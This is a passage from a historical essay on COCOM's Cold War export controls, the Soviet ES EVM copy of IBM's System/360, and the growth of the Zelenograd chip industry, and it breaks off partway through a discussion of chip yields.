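# COCOM technology controls and the US–Soviet military competition

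## How the West controlled technology sales to the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, was the informal body through which the United States and its allies agreed, from 1949 to 1994, which goods to withhold from communist states. Its lists covered weapons and nuclear materials, but most of its work concerned dual-use technology, meaning goods such as computers, electronics and machine tools that had both civilian and military applications. Soviet planners wanted these goods for ordinary factories as well as for arms, Western firms wanted to sell them, and COCOM's members argued for four decades about which ones to restrict. American restrictions on advanced chips for China have revived debate over how well the embargo worked. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw lessons from it for present policy.

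### A committee without a treaty

The United States, Britain and France planned COCOM in secret talks in the late 1940s, as the Berlin crisis and the first Soviet atomic test raised tension with Moscow. They completed the framework in November 1949, and COCOM began work on 1 January 1950 with those three countries plus Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to seventeen. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out as neutrals. Both could supply some of the listed goods, and they cooperated informally but not always predictably.

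No treaty bound COCOM's members. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that a written founding agreement had ever existed. Governments had no legal duty to attend meetings or obey decisions, and COCOM could not punish those that disobeyed. Several members preferred this arrangement. West German officials said that a formal organization would probably collapse, because the French and others would not acknowledge it publicly and national parliaments would have to debate the embargo openly.

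American aid held COCOM together at first. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, while its total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. It never carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. After that, the embargo depended on the allies agreeing that some embargo was worth having.

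### Lists, licences and exceptions

COCOM kept three lists. The munitions and atomic energy lists caused little dispute. The industrial list covered dual-use goods, which it divided into three groups by how strictly they were controlled. Members agreed not to sell the first group, the embargoed items, without special permission. They could sell the second group up to a fixed quantity or value. They could sell the third group freely, provided that the exporting government monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale.

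The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958. In 1976 it had 149 items. COCOM did not publish the list, but each government wrote the entries into its own regulations. The American regulations marked which controls were purely American, so anyone could work out most of the COCOM list by removing those. Members at first revised the list every few years. Later they reviewed a quarter of it each year, a system the National Academies call continuous review.

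An exporter dealt with its own government, not with COCOM. A West German machine-tool maker, for example, applied for a licence under West German law. If the item was on the embargo list, the government could ask COCOM for an exception, which allowed that particular sale. Delegates met every week in Paris to consider these requests. Decisions had to be unanimous, so one objection was enough to stop a sale. The rules called for an answer within 18 days, with a two-week extension and further weekly ones if the applicant agreed.

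The United States missed these deadlines more than any other member. Five departments reviewed each case, with the CIA advising, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that some American officials did not know the deadlines existed. COCOM nevertheless approved nearly all requests. In the 1970s, about half of them came from American exporters. A government could declare a national interest and go ahead with a sale despite a refusal. Members did this only about a dozen times in thirty years, though governments often found it easier not to submit awkward cases.

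### What Washington added alone

The American embargo was always wider than COCOM's. The Export Control Act of 1949 gave the executive branch broad authority to decide which products and technical data needed a licence and to penalize violators, and the National Academies found that this authority survived later revisions almost intact. The United States used that authority to keep a longer and stricter national control list than any other member.

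The United States also claimed control over American goods after they had left the country. A French company that had bought an American component under licence and wanted to re-export it to Moscow had to apply to the US Department of Commerce, just as an American company would. This rule gave the United States a second veto, outside COCOM, over sales that the committee might have allowed. The rule's reach depended on how much American technology the allies used, which in computing was a great deal.

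The allies resented the US re-export rule more than they resented COCOM. West German officials complained that Washington refused re-export licences for short-lived political reasons that nobody abroad could predict. French officials suspected a commercial motive, because the Americans could hold up a French sale while American firms supplied the same customer through European subsidiaries. American executives believed that France, West Germany and Japan let their own firms evade export controls, although the Office of Technology Assessment found the evidence for this mostly anecdotal.

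### How officials judged a computer

Computers took up more of COCOM's time than any other product, and they show why dual-use goods were so hard to classify. Time magazine reported that American agencies used the Cyber 74, a Control Data mainframe, to interpret satellite data, decipher intercepted codes and analyse tracking reports on Soviet submarines. A similar machine could just as easily run a payroll. Officials therefore relied on computing power as the test. They treated computers below a certain level as safe to sell and looked closely at the buyers of more powerful ones.

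From about the early 1970s to the end of the 1980s they expressed that power as a processing data rate, or PDR, in millions of bits per second. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, describes it as essentially a bit-processing rate for arithmetic. Hong Kong, then a British colony, printed the whole formula in its *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988), in wording that matches the American definitions Lawrence quotes. For arithmetic on whole numbers, known as fixed-point arithmetic, it runs:

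PDR = (0.85 × A + 0.15 × M + 0.55 × N) ÷ (0.85 × Ta + 0.15 × Tm)

A and M are the lengths in bits of the instructions to add and to multiply. N is the length of the shortest number the machine works on, with a minimum of 16 bits. Ta and Tm are the times, in microseconds, that an addition and a multiplication take. The formula divides the bits handled in a typical operation by the time the operation takes, and its weights assume 85 additions for every 15 multiplications. A longer formula covers floating-point arithmetic, which scientific work needs for very large and very small numbers. The *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* give a machine the higher of its two rates, and a floating-point rate of zero if it has no floating-point instructions.

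IBM's System/370 Model 145, a mid-range business mainframe that customers first received in 1971, makes a convenient example. Datapro Research Corporation (1975), in *IBM System/370*, lists 2.14 microseconds for an addition and 20.1 for a multiplication. An instruction that refers to one place in memory is 32 bits long, and the shortest binary number is 16 bits. Floating-point instructions were an optional extra, and for a machine without them the sum is:

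(0.85 × 32 + 0.15 × 32 + 0.55 × 16) ÷ (0.85 × 2.14 + 0.15 × 20.1) = 40.8 ÷ 4.834 ≈ 8.4 million bits per second

This is an illustration, not an official rating. It applies the 1988 wording to an older machine, and the published times are for 32-bit numbers.

In the early 1970s, a result of 8.4 million bits per second would have put the Model 145 just above the limit for simplified approval. An American decision memorandum in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) gives that limit as 8 million and directs the United States to propose raising it to 32 million in COCOM's 1974 review. Under the proposal, COCOM would automatically approve a computer below the new limit after 28 days, on conditions. The buyer would have to promise in writing to use the computer peacefully and open the computer room to inspection, and the seller would have to visit monthly (quarterly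 for weaker machines) and report. Officials would judge faster computers case by case and allow only demonstrably peaceful uses. The proposal also capped main memory at 4.72 million bits, so a Model 145 with its full two million bytes (about 16 million bits) would have exceeded the memory limit despite meeting the speed limit.

COCOM raised the ceiling to 48 in July 1984. A press report, *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, called this a 50 percent increase, which fits an earlier limit of 32. Some IBM 4300 models now probably qualified for export, while Digital Equipment's VAX 11/782 could remain banned. US officials disagreed about what the figure meant. According to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, Pentagon officials called 48 a "red line" above which mainframes were effectively banned. Commerce officials replied that COCOM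 had explicitly rejected a red line and that the number only triggered closer scrutiny. Tech Monitor later reported a rise from 48 to 78 for the Eastern bloc. The limit for China rose to 550 at the same time, because the allies by then treated Beijing far more leniently than Moscow.

The measure worked poorly once designers began to build computers out of many processors. Lawrence gave an example from the rules for China. Exporters could sell sixteen linked processors, each rated at 88 and each with its own memory, because officials rated every processor separately. They could not sell two of the same processors sharing one larger memory, although that machine was far less capable, because officials then had to add the ratings together. By the 1990s American rules used a different unit, millions of theoretical operations per second.

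### What a chip gives a weapon

The integrated circuit, or chip, was behind the dispute over computers. A transistor is an electronic switch, and a computer is a very large number of them wired together. Until the 1960s, workers built military electronics by soldering separate transistors and other parts onto boards. An integrated circuit puts the transistors and their wiring on one small piece of silicon in a single manufacturing process.

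Smaller transistors make a missile's electronics lighter, so it can carry more fuel or explosive. They also draw less power, so the missile needs smaller batteries and less cooling. Signals travel shorter distances and the circuit works faster, which lets a guidance computer correct the missile's course more often or pick a target out of a noisy radar picture.

Moving connections inside chips improves reliability because it leaves fewer soldered joints that can fail. Suppose that each joint has a 99.99 percent chance of surviving a flight, and that the device fails if any joint does. A device with 10,000 joints survives about 37 percent of the time. If all but 100 of those connections are moved inside chips, it survives 99 percent of the time. Engineers can reach good reliability with older parts by testing them heavily and installing spares, but this adds weight and cost.

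A chip factory can make parts for both radios and missiles, so selling production equipment was a more serious matter than selling any single computer. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a sale of French semiconductor technology to Poland that American rules would have forbidden and that had probably already helped Soviet chip-making. The American memorandum that proposed loosening the limits on finished computers kept the restrictions on the means of making them, an early sign of the later shift toward controlling know-how.

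### Three claims about the embargo

Whether COCOM worked depends on its purpose. Lind and Mastanduno point out that it failed if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, because Soviet forces threatened NATO for four decades. They are more hesitant about whether it preserved a Western lead in military technology. They cite the economist Philip Hanson, who judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, and a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics.

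Defenders of the embargo say it widened the Soviet lag. This lag is the number of years between an item's first series production in the West and that of its Soviet equivalent. If they are right, the lag should have grown where controls tightened and shrunk where they eased, and a Soviet factory that obtained a forbidden machine should have caught up quickly. The claim looks weak if the factory still fell behind after obtaining the machine, or if the Soviet Union trailed just as far in goods that COCOM never restricted.

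Critics reply that the West's refusal to sell technology drove the Soviet Union to spy and copy. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis on the 1960s, that changes in Western controls produced corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy. If this is right, a Soviet decision to copy a Western design should come after a refusal to sell it. Soviet intelligence shopping lists offer another test. A list full of embargoed goods would support the critics, while one full of goods on open sale would suggest that Soviet agencies stole out of habit or because stealing was cheaper than buying.

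The claim that the embargo intensified the arms race is the hardest to verify. Denying technology to the Soviet Union may have reinforced its leaders' belief that the West was hostile, and inferior electronics may have led them to build more missiles and tanks to compensate. Attributing either effect to the embargo calls for evidence of Soviet decisions that cited it as a reason, since American weapons already gave Moscow ample cause to arm. The embargo could also have slowed the race by delaying Soviet weapons, as Hanson's judgement suggests.

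All three claims are hard to test because the embargo and central planning weighed on Soviet industry over the same decades, so nobody can observe the effect of either one alone. Planning alone could account for much of the lag. Lind and Mastanduno think that perhaps the most important factor was the Soviet system's inability to develop civilian technology and to absorb what it acquired, meaning to put a technology into regular production and spread it from one industry to others.

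A longer Soviet lag in listed goods than in unlisted ones is weak evidence that the embargo worked. When American officials reviewed the list, they compared what Western and communist countries could each make, and they had little reason to embargo something the Soviet Union already produced well. Listed goods would therefore show a longer lag even if the embargo had no effect. The lag also cannot simply be divided into a part due to planning and a part due to COCOM, because planning can change how much an embargo hurts. An economy that uses imported machines poorly loses less when it cannot buy them, but one that invents little of its own loses more. The most informative cases are probably those in which the Soviet Union obtained the technology anyway, since they show how much difference access made.

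### The end of COCOM

After the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, COCOM members cut the industrial list and approved sales they would earlier have refused. In August 1990 Washington licensed the sale of six Control Data mainframes for safety studies of Soviet nuclear power reactors. The company called them the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the Soviet Union (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets*, 1990). A rule in the Federal Register (1994) raised the US threshold for classifying a machine as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 million theoretical operations per second. The members dissolved COCOM on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participants, including Russia. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods but names no target country, and no participant can veto another's sale.

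## The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided that its main general-purpose computers would run the same programs as the System/360, a family of mainframes that IBM announced in 1964. The Soviet Union and five East European allies then designed their own versions, the ES EVM, also called Ryad. COCOM controlled computers closely, so the project is a good test of whether the embargo widened the Soviet lag and whether it drove Soviet industry to copy.

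### Fast machines, little software

Soviet engineers had their first stored-program computer, the MESM, working in 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC, the first machine of that type. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into series production. The American lead then grew until it was overwhelming by the mid-1960s (Goodman, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, 1979).

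The best Soviet machine of that time was the BESM-6, designed at Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow and used mainly for scientific and engineering calculation. It had many features of the British Atlas computer. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in series production, and factories built more than 150 of the machines between 1965 and 1977. The BESM-6 was about as fast as the CDC 3600 from the American firm Control Data, but much less powerful than the CDC 6600 of 1963–64. Its small, slow main memory and a shortage of reliable tape drives, disks and printers held it back.

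By then 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers or parts for them, and more than 30 plants were making them, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, who wrote the review, was chief designer of the ES EVM from 1977 to 1990. The plants followed no common standard, so a program for a Minsk computer would not run on a Ural or a BESM. Even owners of the same model could not always share programs, because they had to maintain their own machines and had often altered them.

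Most Soviet programmers wrote in machine language, the numerical code built into each processor. Languages closer to English and ordinary mathematics existed, but the program that translated them could fill most of a Soviet computer's memory. In September 1969 the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn, who chaired the state commission on computing, told officials that Soviet software was roughly where American software had been in 1960.

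### Original designs, ICL or IBM

IBM had designed the System/360 so that a program written for a small model would also run on every larger one, which let users move to a bigger machine without rewriting their programs. Soviet planners wanted the same for factories and ministries, and the state plan for 1966 called for a family of compatible computers with speeds from 10,000 to 1 million operations per second. Mikhail Sulim, who ran computer production at the Ministry of Radio Industry, set the task.

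He gave it first to Lebedev's institute, which could have built the family on Soviet lines. The institute replied with a report of about fifty pages, sceptical of the whole idea. Lebedev expected large and small computers to solve different kinds of problem, so he saw little need to move programs between them. Kuzminskiy (2023) finds the institute's reluctance understandable, since the planned machines were slower than the BESM-6 and were not meant for science. Bashir Rameev's bureau in Penza had come closest to a compatible family with its Ural-11, -14 and -16, but programmers found these machines difficult, and they were poorly suited to data processing. Goodman doubts that factories made more than 1,000 of them.

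On 27 January 1967 a commission under Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture. Przhijalkovskiy writes that nobody proposed an alternative. In *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) conclude from declassified archives that leading scientists did propose alternatives and that the authorities ignored them. They blame ministries that put their own interests first and leaders who underestimated the computer industry's importance. Przhijalkovskiy spent much of his career on the ES EVM, so he had some reason to remember more agreement than there was.

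Western observers gave very different dates for the decision to copy the System/360. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior Soviet academician had leaked it about ten years earlier, whereas the official history gave December 1969. A CIA study inferred that work on some models must have begun before 1969. According to participants, the government confirmed the IBM plan at the end of 1967 and then nearly reversed it, which explains part of the confusion.

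In August and September 1969, Rameev, by then a deputy chief designer, proposed switching to the System 4, made by the British computer company ICL, or to the similar Siemens 4004. Soviet organizations already had some of these machines, the technology was easier to get, and the Europeans were ready to help. Sulim, now a deputy minister, supported him. The institute in Yerevan did not object but warned of long delays.

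ICL made the System 4 under licence from the American firm RCA, which had modelled its own Spectra 70 series on the System/360. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project for the ES EVM, argues in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the rival systems were so similar that the choice mattered little in principle. However, ICL could offer a licence and engineers to explain the design. The Soviet government studied the offer until the end of 1969, but it did not provide the foreign currency in time and the talks failed.

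Supporters of IBM compatibility included the programmers of the Institute of Applied Mathematics, the designers in Minsk and the project's chief designer, S. A. Krutovskikh. East Germany had also pressed for it and was already working on it. The supporters' main argument was that a compatible Soviet machine could use all the programs written for the System/360. Goodman estimated that IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of working years on these programs. The Institute of Applied Mathematics also found that IBM programs took up only a third to two thirds of the memory that similar programs needed on a BESM-6, which was valuable where memory was scarce.

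The available documentation also favored the IBM design. Levin recalls that Soviet bookshops sold translated System/360 manuals, while the European firms had nothing as complete. Changing models after two years of preparation would also have wasted a great deal of work. In December 1969 the minister of radio industry, V. D. Kalmykov, met Lebedev, Dorodnitsyn and other senior figures and decided to keep the IBM architecture. According to Kuzminskiy, Dorodnitsyn had by then turned against copying. Rameev left the project and Sulim left the ministry.

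According to Przhijalkovskiy, the embargo was a reason not to copy IBM, because engineers doubted that it made sense to reproduce an American design without reliable access to the original documents. RCA and several Japanese companies copied the same architecture to sell to IBM's customers, though they faced no embargo. The ES EVM is therefore poor evidence that Western refusals caused Soviet copying. The embargo did affect how Soviet engineers copied the design, since it ruled out as much help from IBM as a licence would have brought.

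### What the engineers had to rebuild

A computer's architecture is what a programmer can see: the instructions, the data formats, and the rules by which the processor exchanges data with disks and printers. IBM published these in its manuals because customers needed them to write programs, and patents did not protect them. To follow them, Soviet designers had to give up some of their own conventions, including how they grouped bits. The System/360 handled data in groups of eight bits, called bytes, and in multiples of eight up to 64, while the BESM-6 used groups of six bits and the Minsk-32 groups of seven.

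The manuals did not explain how to build the machine, so Soviet and East European engineers had to design the processor's internal logic and circuits, the power supplies, the memory, and the disk and tape drives. IBM's early System/360 machines used hybrid circuits, a halfway stage between separate transistors and chips, but the ES EVM used more modern integrated circuits from the start.

Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, called the ES EVM family "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. A year later Goodman preferred "functional duplication". Full reverse engineering would have meant taking an IBM computer apart and copying it so closely that the two machines could exchange parts, and he knew of no country that had done this with a large computer. An ES EVM processor ran IBM's programs and accepted IBM's connections, but its components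 were different.

Programmers also had to adapt IBM's two main operating systems, DOS and OS, to the new hardware. An operating system manages a computer's memory and devices and runs other programs. From 1973 the Minsk plant supplied its computers with a version of DOS that could run three tasks at once and included translators for Fortran, Cobol and other programming languages.

The designers did much of their early work without an IBM machine to test against. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, writes that Soviet programmers travelled to East Germany in 1970 to use an IBM computer there. The project's Moscow institute began using its first System/360, a second-hand machine, in 1971. Several East European countries had legally bought small and medium-sized models, which came with the software and membership of SHARE, IBM's main user group.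 Soviet agents and smugglers obtained other equipment, though Goodman thought the information they sought was not especially hard to find.

The project employed about 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers at some 70 institutes and plants. National interests limited its unity, with Hungary contributing a model based on a small French computer and Czechoslovakia one based on its own design. Neither was properly compatible with the rest. The Soviet defence ministry's inspectors supervised the final designs. Przhijalkovskiy thinks this made the computers heavier, slower to develop and more expensive, although the ministry bought no more than a fifth of them. Levin defends the arrangement, arguing that military standards improved reliability, but admits that reliability "leaved much to be desired".

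### How far the copies lagged

Designers chose target speeds rather than copying particular IBM models, so the table compares each machine with the start of the IBM family it followed. Production dates come mainly from Goodman, and speeds, in thousands of operations per second, come from Przhijalkovskiy.

| IBM family | ES EVM model | Designed in | Series production | Planned speed | Actual speed | Lag in years |
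|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 (1965) | ES-1020 | Minsk | 1972 | 10–20 | 20 | 7 |
| System/360 (1965) | ES-1030 | Yerevan | by May 1973 | 100 | 70 | about 8 |
| System/360 (1965) | ES-1040 | East Germany | by early 1974 | – | 250 | 8–9 |
| System/360 (1965) | ES-1050 | Moscow | after May 1973 | 500 | 450 | more than 8 |
| System/360 (1965) | ES-1060 | Moscow | 1977 | 2,000 | – | 12 |
| System/370 (1971) | Ryad-2 models | several countries | 1979–82 (forecast) | – | – | 8–11 |

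The lag for the largest machines is somewhat overstated, because IBM did not release all its models in 1965. Even so, Goodman estimated that the Soviet bloc took as long to copy the finished design as IBM had taken to create it. The copies were not especially fast, either. Designers intended the ES-1050 to match the BESM-6, which had been in production since 1965.

The Soviet lag was growing before the decision to copy IBM. The Ural family reached production in 1965, four or five years after the IBM 1400 series, which Goodman considers its real counterpart. The first ES EVM machines came seven to nine years after the System/360. For 1985, *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman 1989) cites estimates of a general computing gap of 10 to 15 years, though these measure something different from the table. Copying clearly did not reverse the decline, but the figures do not show that copying started it.

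The Soviet bloc also struggled to build enough machines. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970, while the bloc had several thousand ES EVM computers in operation at the end of the 1970s. Production in the first half of that decade may have reached only a third of the plan.

### What the export controls held back

Goodman's later chapter, *The Impact of U.S. Export Controls on the Soviet Computer Industry*, covers software, main memory, disk drives, electronic components and large scientific computers, five technologies for which controls had very different histories and chances of success. His 1979 article has evidence on each.

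Goodman wrote that the West had no effective way to withhold the System/360's operating systems or their documentation. Thousands of IBM customers around the world had copies, and Soviet specialists could legitimately meet Western colleagues and hire Western consultants. He thought a serious attempt to stop this would have harmed the United States more than the Soviet Union.

Main memory in these machines consisted of ferrite cores, tiny magnetic rings that each stored one bit. The West had used them since the 1950s, yet Soviet plants delivered little more than half of the memory planned for the ES EVM. This shortfall looks more like a failure of production than of access to technology. It also made it harder to run the IBM programs that had been the reason for copying IBM.

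The shortage of disk drives and other peripherals had a similar cause. Planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many processors it made, so managers gave peripherals less attention. In 1973 customers could order only about half of the peripherals announced for the ES EVM, and most of these were comparable to IBM's products of the mid-1960s. Bulgaria started with the weakest industry of the partners but became the bloc's specialist in disk drives. Goodman found this surprising and suspected Soviet help. If Bulgaria could learn to make disk drives within a few years, the embargo was at most a partial obstacle.

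The controls are more likely to have had a real effect through components. An earlier Soviet family, the M-2000 and M-3000, used IBM's instruction set in the late 1960s, and Goodman attributes its failure partly to inadequate circuits. RCA sold a large computer with integrated circuits in late 1965. Soviet industry used them in a small machine by 1968–69, but not successfully in a medium-sized one until 1972–73. Withholding chips and the equipment to make them could therefore delay a computer family, even when the architecture was public.

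Refusing to sell large scientific computers probably deprived Soviet users of much computing time, but it would have hindered Soviet designers less. Goodman distinguishes a product from the know-how needed to make it, and a factory can learn little about building mainframes from a single imported one. The El'brus-1, the Soviet answer to American supercomputers, seems to have followed a design by the American firm Burroughs anyway.

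Goodman places most of the blame for the lag on Soviet choices. The armed forces could have had better transistor computers before 1964 if they had pressed for them, and travel restrictions kept Soviet specialists away from Western colleagues who would have talked to them. By the late 1970s he thought machines were no longer the main limit. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept its ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated and ran three hours a day against a norm of fifteen. These are failures to absorb technology, and *Selling the Russians the Rope?* identifies absorption as the most important long-run question about technology transfer.

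Cappiello gives the embargo a larger role, arguing that it worked through its effect on Soviet policy, and better than American officials realized. In the mid-1960s the United States, under pressure from its allies, began to allow more computer sales to Eastern Europe. Soviet planners took this as a sign that access would keep improving. On 30 December 1967 the party and government passed Resolution 1180/420, which in her account shifted effort from Soviet research to foreign designs and equipment. Moscow also expected its East European partners to buy what it could not buy itself. This made Soviet progress depend on countries that could cut off supplies at any time, and the gap widened further.

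The dates fit this argument only loosely. The compatible family was already in the state plan for 1966, and Dorodnitsyn's commission chose IBM's architecture eleven months before the resolution. Cappiello's description of the resolution as a turn away from Soviet development also goes too far. The Soviet Union gave up designing its own architecture for these machines, but it hired thousands of people to build them. According to Przhijalkovskiy, the resolution gave design work to Minsk and Yerevan and set up a new institute in Moscow.

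Her point about dependence is stronger, because Soviet designers now had to wait for each new IBM family before they could begin their own. But this dependence came from the decision to follow IBM and would have existed without COCOM. A Hoover Institution study reaches a conclusion close to Goodman's. It reports that researchers who looked specifically for an effect of American controls on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of a large one. The clearest harm from the embargo in this case is modest. Moscow designers did not have a System/360 of their own until 1971, four years after choosing to copy it, and neither Levin nor Przhijalkovskiy says how much time this lost them.

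### The Russian dispute over copying

In *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, part technical history and part memoir, Malinovsky calls the decision to copy a foreign model the most disputable moment in Soviet computer history. Critics say it destroyed an independent school of design. Sulim later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". Cappiello reports that several researchers left computing as money for their own projects ran out.

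Sulim's testimony fits this view poorly. He had negotiated with ICL and Siemens, and in 1969 he backed the British machine over the American one, so the path he regretted was also at least partly foreign. The older Soviet school had also borrowed more than its admirers suggest. Soviet engineers based a punched-card calculator on an IBM model as early as 1950, and Goodman concludes that they mostly built equivalents of successful Western products, more slowly than the West had.

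Original Soviet design work also continued. Factories were still making the BESM-6 in 1977, and the ES EVM used only a fraction of known Soviet capacity for building computers. Levin, who defends the IBM decision, praises the PS-2000, a fast Soviet computer that was incompatible with the ES EVM. But Soviet designers also copied in other fields, where nobody had obliged them to follow the System/360. Their minicomputers resembled those of Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment, which suggests that the choice of IBM was part of a wider preference for proven designs. It is impossible to know whether the school of original Soviet design would have flourished with the money and staff that went to the ES EVM, though its record in business computing was weak.

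Defenders of the copying say it saved years of programming. They are probably right about operating systems and translators, since the Soviet Union had little of either and got working versions of both. Levin adds that programmers for the BESM-6 and other Soviet machines borrowed features from IBM's software. Publishers began printing 50,000 to 100,000 copies of a programming textbook, when 10,000 had once been a large run.

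The saving was much smaller for the programs that ordinary users needed. Many of IBM's programs did not suit Soviet enterprises, and too few trained people were available to adapt them. Users also lost programs they already had. Designers tried to make the ES EVM emulate older Soviet computers so that their software could stay in use, but Levin admits that these efforts achieved little.

The best argument for ICL is that British engineers might have shortened the work by sharing their know-how in person. Goodman considers personal contact, as in joint ventures, a very effective way to pass on know-how, and the Soviet bloc had to copy IBM largely from documents. However, ICL would have brought less software than was available for IBM machines, and Levin notes that the European companies themselves later fell further behind IBM.

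## The Soviet chip industry and its lag

Components were the part of the ES EVM that Western controls most plausibly delayed. The Soviet government had begun building a chip industry as early as 1962, several years before it chose IBM's architecture. The industry, based in Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow, produced equivalents of many American chips within a few years of the originals, but it never made nearly as many chips as the American industry did.

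### A town for microelectronics

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor invented the integrated circuit at the end of the 1950s. Soviet engineers were not far behind. Pulsar, a Moscow institute, started work on silicon devices in 1959–60, and Yuri Osokin's group at a Riga factory began supplying circuits in 1962. In *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, Malashevich and Malashevich (2011) credit the plan for a national center to Alexander Shokin, who ran the state committee for electronics and then the ministry that succeeded it. One of the Malasheviches worked for Angstrem, a Zelenograd chip-maker, so they write as insiders with a reputation to defend.

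Shokin needed Nikita Khrushchev's consent to bring research institutes, pilot plants and makers of materials and machinery together in one place. On 4 May 1962 he took Khrushchev to a Leningrad design bureau, where its director, Filipp Staros, showed him a small control computer and a tiny radio. On 8 August the party and government issued the center's founding decree, which provided for five institutes and three pilot plants. By early 1971 the center employed 12,800 people, and in 1976 it became the core of a group of 39 enterprises in several cities with almost 80,000 employees.

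Staros was an American. Physics Today (1985) identified him as Alfred Sarant and his colleague Iosif Berg as Joel Barr, two electrical engineers regarded as competent but not outstanding. According to a CIA history, both had belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring and left the United States undetected. They reached the Soviet Union in 1956. *Integral Memory Cubes* (Lashevsky, Havkin and Lavrentyev, 2014) describes how their team there developed compact ferrite memories for computers. Angstrem later manufactured some of these memories.

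Writers disagree sharply about how much Zelenograd owed to Barr and Staros. Steve Usdin, who interviewed Barr at length, makes the largest claim for them. The Computer History Museum's *The Origins of Zelenograd*, which introduces his work, credits them with managing the creation of the Soviet microelectronics industry. V. S. Sergeev, one of Zelenograd's first institute directors, said they had no technical influence. Another, I. N. Bukreev, recalled that Staros used his Zelenograd office only three or four times. But Bukreev also said that Staros gave his institute four machines for depositing thin films, and that waiting for Zelenograd to build its own would have taken two or three years. Staros became the center's deputy director for science in 1963 and lost the post in 1964. He helped win Khrushchev over and supplied useful early equipment, but the industry was Shokin's project.

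Soviet engineers began copying American circuits at about the same time. According to The Fab's *Copy It*, a popular account, Boris Malin returned from a year as an exchange student in Pennsylvania in late 1961 with a Texas Instruments SN-51 chip in his luggage. That date may be slightly early, since CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) reports that Texas Instruments announced the series that October and mass-produced it only in 1962. Chris Miller, a historian of the industry, writes in *Chip War* that Shokin ordered his engineers to copy the chip exactly. Malin took charge of a new microelectronics department at Pulsar, which already had its own silicon program, and the American chip gave that program a target.

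### How engineers copied a chip

A chip designer draws the circuit as a set of flat patterns, one for each layer. The factory puts each pattern on a glass plate called a mask, coats a slice of silicon with a light-sensitive film and shines light through the mask. Chemicals then etch the areas the light marked out, or heat drives impurities into them to change how they conduct electricity. Someone copying a chip has to work backwards from the finished layers to the drawings.

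The engineers first open the package by prising off a metal lid or dissolving plastic with acid. *Looking inside a vintage Soviet TTL logic integrated circuit* (2020) shows a simple chip from a Soyuz spacecraft clock, a sliver of silicon with white metal wiring on top and fine wires running from its edges to the pins. The engineers photograph the surface through a microscope, strip off the top layer with chemicals and photograph the next one, until they reach bare silicon. They use the photographs to trace every transistor and connection, then work out the circuit diagram and draw new masks, which must align to within a few thousandths of a millimetre.

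Photographs of a chip show how wide its transistors are, but not how deep the impurities go or how concentrated they are. To find the depth, engineers can grind the chip at a shallow angle and stain the exposed edge. They then have to adjust furnace temperatures, times and gases on trial wafers until their version behaves like the original. Soviet engineers had to depart from the American design at this stage. Malashevich and Malashevich write that they could not make exact copies because Soviet materials and equipment differed, so they sometimes settled for a chip that did the same job in another way.

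American analysts who examined Soviet chips agreed. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes the K580 processor as a close but inexact copy of Intel's 8080A. One version, the KR580IK80A, even kept part of Intel's number. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) traces most Soviet integrated circuits to a Western original. But the CIA also found original Soviet work, such as the K587 processor, and noted that many non-communist countries modelled their microprocessors on American ones. Copying was common even where no embargo applied, as it was with the System/360.

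The work of copying a chip grew quickly with the number of transistors. Intel's 8080 had about 6,000, the 8086 had 29,000 and the 80386 of 1985 had 275,000. At one minute per transistor, one person would need about 100 hours to trace the 8080, 480 hours for the 8086 and 4,600 hours, or more than two working years, for the 80386. Finer features also required better microscopes and mask-making machines. The Office of the Secretary of Defense predicted that copying would soon take so much longer that the Soviet lag would widen.

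### Why factories mattered more than designs

A good set of masks is worth little to a factory that spoils most of its chips. A speck of dust, an impurity in the silicon or a misaligned mask can ruin one. If such defects fall at random, the share of working chips, called the yield, is roughly:

yield = e^(−A × D)

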